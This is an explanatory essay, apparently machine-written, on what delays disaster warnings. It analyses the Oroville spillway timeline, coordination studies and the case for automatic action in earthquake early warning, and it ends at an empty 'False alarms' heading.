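# What limits disaster response: coordination, speed, and the case for autonomous AI

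## How the time between detection and safety is measured

Disaster response is what public authorities, emergency services and the people in danger do when a hazard such as a flood, tsunami, wildfire or epidemic threatens or strikes. It includes detecting the hazard, warning people, evacuating them, rescuing those who are caught and treating the injured. Many separate organizations usually share this work. A scientific agency may monitor the hazard, while a private company or state department runs the dam or power line, a sheriff or mayor can order an evacuation, and police and fire crews go door to door.

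When a foreseen hazard still kills people, the response has usually lost time, but people disagree about where. One view is that most of the time goes to passing information between separate organizations, settling who may decide, and getting them to act together. Another is that humans are too slow, and that machines, including artificial intelligence, must act without waiting for a person's approval. Responders may also have lacked resources such as boats, roads, or hospital beds, or nobody may have agreed beforehand what to do. Choosing between these explanations requires cases timed using the same set of intervals.

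### The chain of delays

Between the first sign of a hazard and a person's safety lie eight steps:

1. Detection: an instrument or an observer picks up the sign.
2. Assessment: specialists work out what it means and for which places.
3. Notification: their finding reaches an official who has the power to warn the public.
4. Decision: the official decides to warn.
5. Dissemination: somebody words the message and sends it.
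6. Receipt: the message reaches a person at risk.
7. Start of protective action: that person begins to leave or take shelter.
8. Completed movement: the person reaches a safe place.

Most of the terms for timing these steps come from John Sorensen and Dennis Mileti, two American researchers who have spent decades studying public warnings. They define issuance delay as the time from when the responsible officials learn of a threat to when the first public warning goes out. In *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (2018), they split it into decision delay (from notification to the decision) and dissemination delay (from the decision to the first message). Earlier researchers had not separated the two, so an older figure for issuance may cover the decision alone or both parts. Diffusion time is how long a warning takes to reach the people at risk once officials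 have sent it. Protective action initiation time is how long a person takes to begin acting on a warning after receiving it. People spend much of this time milling, which means checking, asking and conferring before they move.

Sources differ on when to start the clock. Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, start it either when someone first detects the threat or when an emergency manager first hears of it. Sorensen (2015), in *Modeling Emergency Warning Systems for Disaster Reduction*, starts it only at notification. The choice matters most when news is slow to travel from the observer to the official, because a clock that starts at notification leaves out that delay.

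Two further terms describe causes of delay and can apply at any step. Reaction time is the time one informed and authorised person needs to choose an action. Coordination delay is time lost because different people hold the information, authority or resources and are not yet in contact. A duty officer with a water gauge, a siren button and permission to press it loses only reaction time. If the gauge, the permission and the siren belong to three different agencies, the same warning needs two phone calls, either of which may go unanswered. Decision delay as researchers measure it can include both reaction time and coordination delay. An official may spend most of it in a meeting, finding out what others know, and choose only in the last moments.

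### The condition for survival

Lead time is the time between the first usable sign of a hazard and its arrival at a given place. A person who has to move in order to survive does so only if the eight delays together take less time than that:

t(detect) + t(assess) + t(notify) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(receive) + t(start) + t(move) < lead time

Engineers use much the same quantities to estimate deaths from dam failures. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* lists what an estimate must consider, including the number of people at risk, assumptions about warning and evacuation, and the flood's depth, speed and arrival time. Needham, Sorensen and colleagues give dam owners a questionnaire for estimating issuance delay, diffusion and the start of protective action at their own sites.

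Because the total time is the sum of its steps, speeding up one step helps only in proportion to that step's share. If a step takes up a share s of the total time T, making it k times faster reduces the total to T × (1 − s + s/k). However large k grows, the saving cannot exceed a share s of the original total. If deciding takes a tenth of the time, for example, deciding instantly would shorten the total by only a tenth. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

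Saving a tenth of the time may still matter, because what counts is whether a person reaches safety before the hazard arrives. Someone who would otherwise be five minutes late needs only five minutes saved, from any step, while no saving matters much to someone with hours to spare. The steps also don't always happen in sequence. Sorensen and Mileti point out that some people start to leave before any official warning because of what they see or hear from others, so adding up the steps overstates their delay.

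The last term, movement, depends on what officials ask people to do. Mileti and Sorensen's handbook recommends driving away mainly for people who have a long time before the flood arrives. People with little time may have to go on foot, climb to a higher floor or get into a stronger building nearby. When lead time is very short, a closer refuge can save more minutes than a faster warning.

Sometimes the people nearest a hazard have almost no lead time, and the chain from detection to safety has hardly begun when it reaches them. When a tank car leaked chlorine in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, the warning over the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television, came 2 hours and 29 minutes after the breach (Siam, Lindell and Wang, 2024, *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions*).

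### How much lead time different hazards allow

Lead times range from seconds to weeks, and the table gives their orders of magnitude. Figures without a named source are calculated from textbook wave speeds or from round numbers chosen for illustration, and real events vary widely around them.

| Hazard | Typical lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Seconds | The damaging waves travel at about 3.5 km per second and cover 100 km in 29 seconds |
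| Near-field tsunami | Minutes | 100 km of water 1,000 m deep takes 17 minutes to cross |
| Failing dam spillway | About an hour | Estimate given to the sheriff at Oroville (Sorensen and Mileti) |
| Wildfire | Hours, sometimes less | A front 10 km away that advances at 5 km per hour arrives in 2 hours |
| Far-field tsunami | Hours | 7,000 km of ocean 4,000 m deep takes about 10 hours to cross |
| Hurricane | Days | Coastal residents heard that Hurricane Floyd was two to three days away (Siam and colleagues) |
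| Epidemic | Weeks | Five rounds of infection at five days each take 25 days |

A near-field tsunami strikes within minutes of a nearby earthquake, while a far-field tsunami takes hours to cross an ocean. Because both have wavelengths much longer than the water is deep, their speed is the square root of gravitational acceleration times depth, or roughly 200 metres per second in the deep ocean. For a far-field tsunami, as Siam and colleagues describe it, a national centre detects the event, projects which coasts it will reach and alerts state and local emergency managers, who then warn residents. A near-field tsunami arrives too soon for that process, so people on the coast must take the shaking itself as their warning. Earthquake early warning has only seconds to work with, which is too little time for officials to confer.

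Officials also have to estimate lead time. They can calculate a tsunami's arrival time quite accurately once they know where it started. It is much harder to predict when a damaged structure will give way, and the estimate may change by an hour while people are discussing it.

### Delays after the message goes out

The public's part of the chain differs from person to person, so researchers describe it with curves. Sorensen and Mileti model diffusion by asking what share of the still unwarned people hears the warning in each short interval:

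newly warned = U × (B + C − B × C)

Here U is the share of people not yet warned, B the chance of hearing from an official channel such as television or a phone alert, and C the chance of hearing from another person. Subtracting B × C avoids double-counting people who hear from both. C grows with the number of people already warned, since only they can tell others. Word of mouth therefore can't begin until some people have been warned, which is one reason why a late first message delays later warnings by more than the time it was late.

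Siam and colleagues simulated how warnings spread through an official system and through a network of friends and neighbours. For a rapid-onset hazard, the official system took 180 minutes to warn 92 per cent of residents, while the network took 13 minutes to reach 90 per cent. For a slow-onset hazard, the network took 1,118 minutes, or over 18 hours. These results depend on the model's assumptions about who passes a warning on. If the official figure is right, though, such a system is too slow to rely on for a near-field tsunami, however quickly the decision to warn is made.

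For the start of protective action Sorensen and Mileti use a second curve. The share of people who have begun to act t minutes after their first warning is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t² / (a × b²))

where a and b are constants chosen to match how well a community has prepared. Setting P to one half gives a median of b × √(a × ln 2). On their best planning curve half the people have started after 21 minutes and nine-tenths after 38 (arithmetic from their constants). They know of no actual community that has managed this. The two middle curves, which they think cover most American communities, have medians of 46 and 100 minutes, and on the worst curve half the people are still where they were after more than four hours. These are planning assumptions, and a rather rough guide to any particular afternoon. But in an ordinary town they make the public's hesitation as large a term as anything the officials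 do.

### Oroville Dam, 12 February 2017

The near-failure of a spillway at Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest dam in the United States, is one of the few emergencies recorded in enough detail to fill in the chain minute by minute. The dam normally releases surplus water through a gated concrete chute. Beside the chute is an emergency spillway, a concrete crest from which water runs down a bare hillside. On 7 February 2017, after a very wet month, a large hole opened in the chute. Managers cut back its flow, the lake rose, and on the morning of 11 February water poured over the emergency crest for the first time since the dam was built.

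The following day the water began to erode the hillside back toward the crest. According to Sorensen and Mileti, the geologists on site began to worry at about 2:00 pm, when they estimated that the erosion would reach the base of the crest in two hours. If it did, a block of the crest might topple and bring down the blocks next to it, releasing a wave up to 30 feet high. Decision-makers at the top of the dam discussed when this became an emergency and who had the power to declare one. Mobile reception was spotty, and experts communicated partly by travelling back and forth to the command post. Photographs of the erosion reached the incident commander there at about 3:00, and some time later he asked whether the sheriff knew about it.

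Kory Honea, the sheriff of Butte County, had thought the incident was nearly over and had stopped at the command post on his way home to thank the staff. Sorensen and Mileti say he learned of the danger at around 3:30, when a meeting began. A dam safety official then reported that the erosion was advancing at 30 feet an hour and had about 30 feet to go. Honea asked whether anyone could give him a reason not to evacuate. Nobody did, and at 3:50 he decided to evacuate. The first public message went out at 4:21.

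The public message came 141 minutes after the geologists' concern. Information took 90 of those minutes (64 per cent) to reach the person with authority. The decision took 20 (14 per cent), and wording and sending the message took 31 (22 per cent). The next table shows how much time different improvements would have saved if every other step had taken as long as it did. Its last column gives the time left before 4:50, when the experts' 3:50 estimate implied the spillway might fail.

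| Change | Minutes saved | Share of 141 minutes | First message | Minutes left before 4:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as it happened) | 0 | 0% | 4:21 | 29 |
| Instant decision at 3:30 | 20 | 14% | 4:01 | 49 |
| Pre-written message | 15–20 | 11–14% | 4:01–4:06 | 44–49 |
| Sheriff hears at 3:00, with the commander | 30 | 21% | 3:51 | 59 |
| Sheriff hears at 2:00, with the geologists | 90 | 64% | 2:51 | 119 |

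Sorensen and Mileti estimated how much time a pre-written message would have saved. Their estimate is less than the full 31 minutes because somebody still had to activate the warning system. Other times in their study support the estimate. At 4:10 the state's Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, sent an evacuation message to 161 officials and agencies, and the sheriff's public message 11 minutes later used the same text. So the wording was finished within 20 minutes of the decision, and the remaining 11 minutes were spent getting it out to the public.

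The 90 minutes are an upper limit on what better communication could have gained, because some of that time was spent on real assessment. At 2:00 the geologists had a worry and a rough forecast, and a sheriff who heard it then might have taken much longer than 20 minutes to order an evacuation. The half-hour after the photographs reached the command post is easier to call coordination delay, since the commander had the evidence and the sheriff had the authority. Even that half-hour is approximate. Sorensen and Mileti call all their times best estimates, and Honea may have overheard the briefing before 3:30, which would shift some minutes from notification to decision without changing the total. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), the engineers who investigated the incident, cite command-post notes that record the evacuation order at 3:44, six minutes earlier.

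The 20 minutes of decision also included more than reaction time. Honea spent them learning how fast the erosion was moving, how long it would take to get the situation under control (several hours, he heard) and what the flood would cover. The only flood map at the command post showed a collapse of the entire dam, which would have put downtown Oroville under 150 feet of water. Once he knew the rate and the distance, he seems to have decided almost immediately. Sorensen and Mileti think the decision may have taken longer mainly because there were no agreed thresholds linking particular signs of failure to particular warnings.

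A machine that only replaced the sheriff's judgement at 3:30 would have saved at most 20 minutes. One that watched the hillside and sent warnings itself at 2:00 could have removed both the notification and decision stages, saving 110 minutes, or 78 per cent, but only if someone had already decided how much erosion justified an evacuation.

It would also have evacuated people for a flood that never came. Operators opened the main chute further, the lake fell, and by about 8:00 pm water had stopped running over the emergency crest. According to the Independent Forensic Team, about 188,000 residents were under the evacuation order. Because the spillway held, nobody can check how many lives the time savings in the table would have saved. The household steps took additional time beyond the 141 minutes. In Sorensen and Mileti's survey of residents, the median evacuation in Butte County took an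 hour and a half.

Two counties downstream, Yuba and Sutter, had to repeat the official part of the chain for themselves.

| County | Minutes from 2:00 pm to notification | Decision delay | Dissemination delay | Issuance delay | First county message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | 90 | 20 | 31 | 51 | 4:21 |
| Yuba | 120 | 45 | 48 | 93 | 5:33 |
| Sutter | 180 | 50 | 13 | 63 | 6:03 |

The two counties with longer delays were further from the dam and would have had hours before the water arrived, so Sorensen and Mileti do not treat those delays as poor performance. With only three counties, they also could not estimate how much any single factor contributed. The National Weather Service sent an alert to mobile phones across all three counties at 4:35, so residents had another source of warning.

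The reasons for the delays were quite different, however. Yuba's sheriff got Honea's call at 4:00 and drove to the county's emergency centre to meet his colleagues before deciding. Sutter's sheriff recalled hearing only at about 5:00, from the Department of Water Resources, although according to the study Honea had called both neighbouring sheriffs. Sutter's sheriff then made the decision with the fire chief and the county administrator. Both counties could adapt the text that Butte had already sent. Sutter's equipment worked, and its message went out in 13 minutes. In Yuba, the system for sending the alert over several channels failed, and the message took 48 minutes.

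## The case that coordination is the limit

Those who think coordination limits disaster response point out that an informed official can decide quickly, as Butte County's sheriff did at Oroville. They argue that most of the delay builds up between organizations.

One fire service can usually deal with a house fire alone, but a disaster draws in organizations that rarely work together and gives them tasks that none of them normally does. The number of possible links between them also grows faster than the number of organizations. A group of n organizations has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 organizations have 6 possible links and 20 have 190. Most of those links are unnecessary, but during the emergency somebody has to work out which ones matter.

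Sociologists have made this case for decades. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, distinguished the demands a hazard creates, such as rescue and medical care, from those the response creates, such as finding out what other agencies are doing. In *Disaster Crisis Management* (1988), Quarantelli identified communication, authority and coordination as the main difficulties. He noticed that officials disagree about what coordination means. Some think it means telling other agencies what they have decided to do, while others expect one body to decide for everyone.

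Field research had found that people and organizations mostly keep functioning and improvise in a disaster. In *Community Emergency Planning* (1994), Dynes therefore wanted planners to connect what people were already doing, rather than impose the stricter chain of command that many officials favor. He thought planners had borrowed from the military the idea that disaster brings chaos, which only command can control. Louise Comfort, a scholar of public administration, added in *Crisis Management in Hindsight* (2007) that communication and coordination depend on people first recognising that a risk is growing. Part of the delay therefore comes from failing to recognise the emergency, since an official who reads a report without seeing an emergency in it has no reason to pass it on.

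### Information, authority and joint action

Coordination can delay a response because the people with information can't act on it or don't know who needs it. In *Helicopter emergency medical services in major incident management*, a national survey of Norwegian air-ambulance and rescue crews, pilots reported having to contact a median of two coordination centres, and a centre told them about other aircraft involved in only half of incidents. Eleven centres were dispatching eleven helicopter services, so one centre may not have known what another had sent.

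Authority may also be unclear or lie with someone else. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) cites a responder who said that when people ask who is in charge, the usual reply is "Of what?", since each agency is in charge of something. Agencies send delegates to a shared emergency operations centre to settle disputes, but the delegates often lack the power to decide anything. Sometimes the law gives the authority to another body. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2019 about two-thirds of the country's 3,000 counties had no direct access to the federal platform that sends alerts to mobile phones, radio and television. Their officials had to ask another authority, such as the state, to send alerts for them.

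Other actions only work if several organizations take part. A county that evacuates people along a road into the next county needs that county to keep the road open. Agencies' plans can also conflict. Donahue and Tuohy report that several agencies may each count the same borrowed equipment among their own reserves, so plans that look adequate individually can't all be carried out at once.

*Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents* (Bernfeld, 2020) includes one emergency manager's account of how all of this can affect a single alert. It is night, and the county controls the city's access to the federal platform. The commander at the scene recognises a threat and calls a dispatcher, who records the request and takes it to a supervisor. The supervisor helps write the message and may have permission to send it to residents by automated phone call, but she rarely does this,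 so she calls the city's emergency manager at home. He enters the message, checks it and sends the phone calls. Then he calls the county dispatcher, who writes the message down again and transfers him to the county's emergency manager. The county's manager enters it once more and sends the alert to mobile phones.

The mobile alert is the fourteenth of 15 steps, and by then the request has passed through six people. The interviewee gave no times, but if each of the five handovers took five minutes, they would add 25 minutes even if everyone agreed immediately. Faster thinking by any of the six would barely change that. Bernfeld proposes giving more cities direct access to the platform, which would remove the county's part of the process.

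### Do studies of many responses support "usually"?

The night-time alert shows how coordination can cause delay, but one city's procedure is not enough to establish how common such delays are. To conclude that responses usually lose time this way, researchers would need a representative sample of responses, the minutes lost in each, and the cause of each loss. The studies that pool many responses each lack at least two of these.

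Donahue and Tuohy read 21 reports on major American incidents, including the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. The lessons highlighted in the reports covered the same subjects again and again. They also brought together eleven senior incident managers, who named command, communications, planning, resource management and public relations as the recurring problems. When asked what goes wrong on every incident, several immediately described command structures that were unclear, conflicting or isolated from each other.

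This is good evidence that experienced responders keep running into coordination problems, but weak evidence of how often they do. The 21 reports cover only about a dozen events, since four concern Oklahoma City and another four the anthrax attacks of 2001. Donahue and Tuohy call their reading systematic but informal, and they did not code the text. Some of the recurring subjects were successes in one report and failures in another. Donahue and Tuohy also concede that responders are most likely to notice problems in the areas that take up most of their effort.

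Savoia and colleagues (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, examined 91 reports from a national database, 55 on the 2009–2010 influenza pandemic and 36 on Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Two reviewers independently sorted statements from the reports into themes. On running emergency operations centres, 32 reports had enough detail to use, and these contained 179 statements about problems. The table gives the four most common themes. The Incident Command System, which appears in the table, is a standard American scheme for assigning roles and reporting lines in an emergency.

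| Problem | Pandemic reports (119 statements) | Hurricane reports (60 statements) | Share of all 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion over roles and responsibilities | 31 | 11 | 23% |
| Poor knowledge or use of the Incident Command System | 16 | 15 | 17% |
| Difficulty compiling and using situation reports | 19 | 7 | 14% |
| Poor communication within the centre or with outside partners | 11 | 8 | 11% |

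The 23 per cent for confusion over roles in the last column is a share of complaints about coordination, not of all disaster problems. Savoia and colleagues decided beforehand to study public warning, information sharing and operations coordination, so a complaint about too few hospital beds could not be counted. The number of statements about a problem also doesn't measure how much time was lost to it. We can infer little from what the reports leave out, since more than nine in ten of the hurricane reports had no observations about warning the public, which the agencies must surely have done.

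In early 2019 Bernfeld asked 15 American emergency managers more directly what delays or prevents an urgent public alert. He held 13 phone interviews, one of them with three people, and recruited mainly through personal contacts, but also through online forums. The only obstacle he reports hearing in all 13 interviews is the time it takes to confirm that a threat is real. That delay might come from coordination, if someone else has already confirmed the threat, but it might equally come from assessment, as when a fire crew has to drive to a chemical leak and identify the substance.

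Of the 36 obstacles on Bernfeld's list, 16 are listed under organization. Only about six of these are clearly about authority or approval, such as conflicting orders, an undefined chain of command or the need for a superior's consent. Most of the others concern training, staffing or preparation, and one is waking up. Bernfeld says his study did not measure how often each obstacle occurs in real incidents or how many minutes of delay it causes.

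Together, the three support the claim that coordination problems recur across many kinds of disaster and that people who manage disasters consider them serious. None of them supports the claim that coordination is "usually" the limit.

### What inquiries tend to find

Even the claim about recurrence depends on what investigators choose to write down. They know how the event ended, so they can pick out the one unheeded message that mattered from hundreds that looked similar at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people judge an outcome to have been more likely if they have been told it happened. Inquiries also have to address their recommendations to somebody, which can lead them to emphasize problems that agencies can fix, such as the lack of a shared radio channel, over those they can't, such as how fast a river rose.

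Reports that agencies write about themselves may err in the other direction. Managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said that agencies leave out details of their mistakes because they fear blame. Agencies also often write their reports separately, and the accounts can differ so much that one manager wondered whether the writers had been at the same incident.

Another problem is that investigators seldom study responses that went well. One exception is *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, which analysed public health reviews and exercises from 2016 to 2019 and recorded strengths as well as failures. Good coordination between partners was among the greatest strengths, and the lack of a unified command, in which several agencies jointly direct one incident, was among the main challenges. Coordination may appear on both lists because reviewers write about it whether it went well or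 badly. In *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, many of the staff interviewed thought the response was well coordinated, but many others described duplicated work and misunderstandings between teams.

A fairer test would compare good and bad outcomes step by step. The dam-safety page *early warning systems* contrasts dam failures that came with little or no effective warning, such as Malpasset and Vajont, with others where the warning was more adequate, such as Teton and Baldwin Hills. If officials at Teton mislaid as many messages as officials at Malpasset, mislaid messages cannot explain why Teton's warning was better. But researchers would need times for each step, and Sorensen and Mileti say the delay in issuing warnings has rarely been measured systematically or even recorded. They also find it unclear whether an incident command structure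 affects how soon warnings go out, although the 9/11 Commission urged emergency agencies across the country to adopt one.

Some of the few available figures suggest that warnings can depend on officials' judgement even when officials have the information and authority to act without waiting for another organization. According to Bernfeld, a study by Rogers of hazardous chemical releases found that officials took an average of an hour or more longer to warn people in the evening than in the early morning. Rogers attributed this to their preference for evacuating people in daylight. In a survey of emergency managers about tornadoes, also cited by Bernfeld, only 60 per cent said they always warn the public once the National Weather Service has issued a warning. One explained that too many warnings make people complacent.

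### When there is nothing to coordinate

A rival explanation is that responders often lack the means to act. Even agencies that coordinate perfectly can't do much without sirens, vehicles, hospital beds or rehearsed plans. Donahue and Tuohy themselves say that large incidents require more resources than any agency keeps on hand, and that normal purchasing is too slow to fill the gap. Before Katrina, the New Orleans residents who had no way of leaving needed transport as well as an evacuation order.

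Even studies of coordination include evidence that responders lacked working equipment. In Savoia and colleagues' hurricane reports, the most common information-sharing problem was the use of technology (10 of 23 statements), and storm damage to radio and wireless systems caused major difficulties. *A Proposed Methodological Approach for Considering Community Resilience in Technology Development* collected 24 disaster cases and 8 general overviews from rescue experts. Their complaints included missing data networks, unreliable maps, short-lived batteries, and teams on different radio frequencies. Only the last is plainly about coordination. However, the experts belonged to a project developing rescue technology, so they had a reason to notice missing equipment.

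Poor coordination can be hard to separate from a lack of resources. In *Effectiveness and quality of risk communication process in Ethiopia*, members of a team that informed the public about cholera in Addis Ababa blamed bureaucracy, a lack of money and too few staff for slowing them down. The team waiting for its broadcasts sees the same delay whether a tender stalls because a signature is missing, which is a coordination problem, or because the budget is empty.

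To tell a coordination failure from a shortage, it helps to check whether something people needed was idle within reach while they waited. Suppose 1,000 people without cars have to leave a town that has five 50-seat buses, and each round trip takes an hour. The evacuation takes four hours. If another 15 such buses are parked in the next district and a phone call would bring them at once, the evacuation could take one hour, and the missing call is the main cause of delay. If those buses don't exist, the delay comes from a shortage, and a phone call can't shorten it. Whether buses are within reach depends on the lead time, since buses three hours away don't help against a flood due in one hour.

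After the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, fire crews waited away from the scene for about two hours, which points to coordination as the limit. Stronger evidence would come from changing how a service coordinates while keeping its equipment the same. American wildland firefighters order crews and equipment through a shared national system, which Donahue and Tuohy call very effective and which other emergency services had not copied. If coordination is the limit, a service that adopts such a system should get help to the scene sooner with the same equipment, whereas if means are the limit, requests will queue until somebody buys more.

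The limit may also change during a single disaster. In the first hour, the 15 extra buses may be idle because nobody has called the next district. By the third hour, every bus may be full, and then only more buses would help.

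## The case that speed is the limit and machines should act

Some hazards leave no time for a person to approve a response. Suppose strong shaking will reach a railway line in eight seconds, but a controller needs thirty seconds to hear about it and agree to stop the trains. If the controller must approve the stop, the trains will still be running when the shaking arrives. A near-field tsunami can leave almost as little time. People who think speed is the limit conclude that only autonomous action can come in time, meaning action that a machine takes with real effect and without a person approving that particular action.

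They also argue that instruments produce information faster than people can read it. A network of 1,000 seismometers, each taking 100 readings a second, sends in 6 million readings a minute, too many for a duty officer to search for the start of an earthquake. Even a well-judged order is useless if it arrives after the hazard.

The first minute of warning may also prevent more deaths than the next 24. *Earthquake Forecasts* (Ingólfsson, 1994) combined a survey of experts with simple models to estimate how many deaths a completely reliable warning could prevent when a major earthquake hits a Californian city. One minute of warning would prevent about 45 per cent of the deaths, and 25 minutes about 75 per cent. These are best-case figures, because they assume that officials use the best available means of warning people and that everyone who hears the warning immediately does whatever is safest.

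### A narrow claim and a broad one

The narrow claim is that machines should take certain actions, such as stopping a train, without waiting for approval. The broad claim is that emergencies in general now move too fast for people, so machines should run much of the response.

Some railways already let machines act on earthquake warnings. Metrolink, a commuter railway in Southern California, has connected its train control to the public earthquake warning system, so an alert slows or stops trains automatically. According to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake halted three trains in April 2025.

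In emergency management, Scotti di Uccio's *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies* (October 2025) comes closer to the broad claim. He writes that crises escalate at "machine speed", and that when failures spread between power, water and transport networks, manual intervention is "simply too slow to be effective". But he thinks the time is spent observing events and making sense of the data, and he mostly describes a coordination aid that gathers and routes information. He wants emergency managers to stay "on the loop" with final authority over public safety. He gives no timings from real emergencies, and he heads a security and defence engineering firm, so he is hardly a neutral judge of how much technology the field needs.

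Writers on advanced AI supply other parts of the broad claim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "sovereign", an AI system with an "open-ended mandate" to pursue broad objectives in the world, in contrast to a system that carries out one command and then waits for the next. He was comparing possible designs, though, and much of the book is about how such systems could go wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, which would force institutions to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. But it also argues that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

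None of these writers makes the broad claim in full. Scotti di Uccio thinks emergencies move too fast for people but would still keep people in charge. Bostrom describes a machine free to act on its own judgment but doesn't propose it for disasters. The narrow claim has much better evidence, most of it from earthquakes.

### How earthquake early warning works

Earthquake early warning detects an earthquake that has already begun and alerts places that the strong shaking has not yet reached. An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave through the rock. P-waves travel at about 6 km per second and are usually weak. S-waves travel at about 3.5 km per second and do more damage. Signals through cables and radio are far faster than either, which allows a warning to overtake the shaking:

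1. Seismometers near the source record the first P-waves.
2. Software works out the location from the arrival times at several seismometers, and estimates the magnitude from the size of the first movements.
3. It predicts how strongly each area will shake, allowing for distance and the type of ground.
4. If the prediction passes a threshold that officials have set beforehand, the system sends an alert.
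5. Phones sound, and control equipment slows trains, sends lifts to the next floor or closes gas valves.
6. The software revises its estimate as more seismometers report.

Nobody approves any of these steps while the earthquake is happening. The time left at a given place is

warning time = R / v − t(alert) − t(deliver) − t(act)

where R is the distance from the source, v the speed of the S-wave, and the other terms are the seconds the system takes to issue the alert, deliver it and get a response. Where the result is negative, the shaking arrives first. Seismologists call this area the blind zone.

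The main critique of the technology comes from David Wald, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the warning system on the American West Coast. Wald (2020), in *Practical limitations of Earthquake Early Warning*, mapped how such a system would have performed in the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles. He assumed 7 seconds to issue an alert, 2 to deliver it and 5 for a person to react. The table converts those delays into distances at 3.5 km per second, measured from the point underground where the earthquake began.

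| Delays included | Seconds since the earthquake began | Distance the S-wave has travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 7 | 24.5 km |
| Alert and delivery | 9 | 31.5 km |
| Alert, delivery and a person's reaction | 14 | 49 km |

A machine that has a direct data link and reacts instantly can do something useful half as far from an earthquake's source as a person with a phone can. This is the best quantitative support for leaving people out. But few machines that matter react instantly. Wald notes that Bay Area rapid transit trains take about 10 seconds to slow from 70 to 40 miles an hour. People take about as long to get under a table and hold on, with a median of 8.8 seconds in the figures he cites.

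### How well it performs

Japan has the most established earthquake warning system, which has issued public warnings since the mid-2000s. In October 2025, it issued a public warning for a magnitude 5.8 earthquake off Hokkaido 4.3 seconds after first detecting it, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's monthly record of warnings, *緊急地震速報の提供状況*.

The Japan Meteorological Agency also compares its predictions with the shaking that followed, using a scale with ten classes. It counts only areas where it predicted or measured at least class 4, which most people notice even while walking. The agency reports that in the year to March 2026, its predictions were within one class for 90 per cent of those areas and off by three classes or more for 1.9 per cent. The year before, they were within one class for 72 per cent and off by three or more for 14.6 per cent. Accuracy depends a good deal on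 which earthquakes strike, so one good year is weak evidence that the next will be as accurate.

The American system, ShakeAlert, had issued 170 alerts for real earthquakes by December 2025. Its speed depends on having seismometers close to the source. There are few off Cape Mendocino in northern California, and when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake began there, the system took 15 seconds to produce its first estimate, a magnitude of 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. By then the S-wave had travelled over 50 km. A magnitude 5.6 earthquake releases less than a hundredth of the energy of a magnitude 7.0.

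Delivering an alert adds more delay. Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance using “Did You Feel It?”*, compared official alert times with people's reports after six Californian earthquakes. Many respondents had received a shorter warning than expected, a late one, or none. The delay between when the system published an alert and when a phone sounded was substantial and varied widely.

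Even perfect delivery would not answer Wald's main objection, which is that shaking is usually worst near the source, where warnings come too late. At Northridge, all the deaths and nearly all the injuries were in places that no warning could have reached in time. Japan had 14 further fatal inland earthquakes between 2006 and his study, and he found no published evidence that warnings had prevented losses in any of them. Warnings are more likely to help when a large earthquake starts far offshore. In 2011, many residents of damaged areas in north-eastern Japan had up to 15 seconds of warning, and the railway slowed its bullet trains, only one of which derailed.

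Faster computers can't do much about this, because the beginning of an earthquake doesn't reveal how large it will become. A system that sends alerts without waiting for the rupture to grow may warn too small an area, but waiting loses time. ShakeAlert's newer software uses satellite positioning to follow large earthquakes as they grow, and it delays alerts to more distant places so that its estimate can improve.

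Automatic responses are also less common than one might expect. Wald cites a survey of Japanese businesses which found that few used detailed warnings to stop machinery or lifts, even after more than a decade of access. He thinks slowing trains is clearly worthwhile, but he considers stronger buildings much more important for saving lives. So earthquake early warning shows that machines can do something people could not do in time, but so far it is weak evidence that this saves many lives.

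### What makes automatic action acceptable

People accept automatic action here partly because a mistake costs so little. Let p be the probability that the danger is real when the alarm goes off, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If preventing a derailment is worth 999 times as much as a needless stop costs, the railway should stop its trains whenever the chance of dangerous shaking is above 0.1 per cent. If an evacuation could save four times what it costs, officials should order it when the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. Waiting for a person to check the alarm can raise the probability that the danger is real, but it also reduces the benefit of acting, because less can be done in the time that remains. When only eight seconds remain, the check eliminates that benefit.

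Japan requires stronger evidence for alerting people to an earthquake than for controlling machinery. On 1 August 2016, a failed power supply at a single station caused the earthquake early warning system to falsely forecast a magnitude 9.1 earthquake, and some distributors passed the forecast on to the public. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の適切な取り扱いの徹底について* (2016) reminded distributors not to use forecasts from a single station to alert people. They could still use such forecasts to control machinery where speed matters most, as long as the user accepted the risk.

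The response is also fixed in advance, because a train needs to slow down whatever the details of the earthquake. A train stopped by mistake can start again after a few minutes. Closing gas valves is harder to reverse, because someone may have to inspect each building before turning the supply back on. Engineers therefore have reason to require stronger evidence before closing a city's valves than before stopping a train.

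The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is an example of how narrow an automatic action can be. In March 2011 its running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake began, as designed. The tsunami then flooded the backup power supply for cooling, and the operators had to improvise for days.

Most evacuations have none of these features. The right route depends on which roads are open, a mistaken order can send people into traffic or danger, and nobody can quickly bring back thousands of households.

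### False alarms

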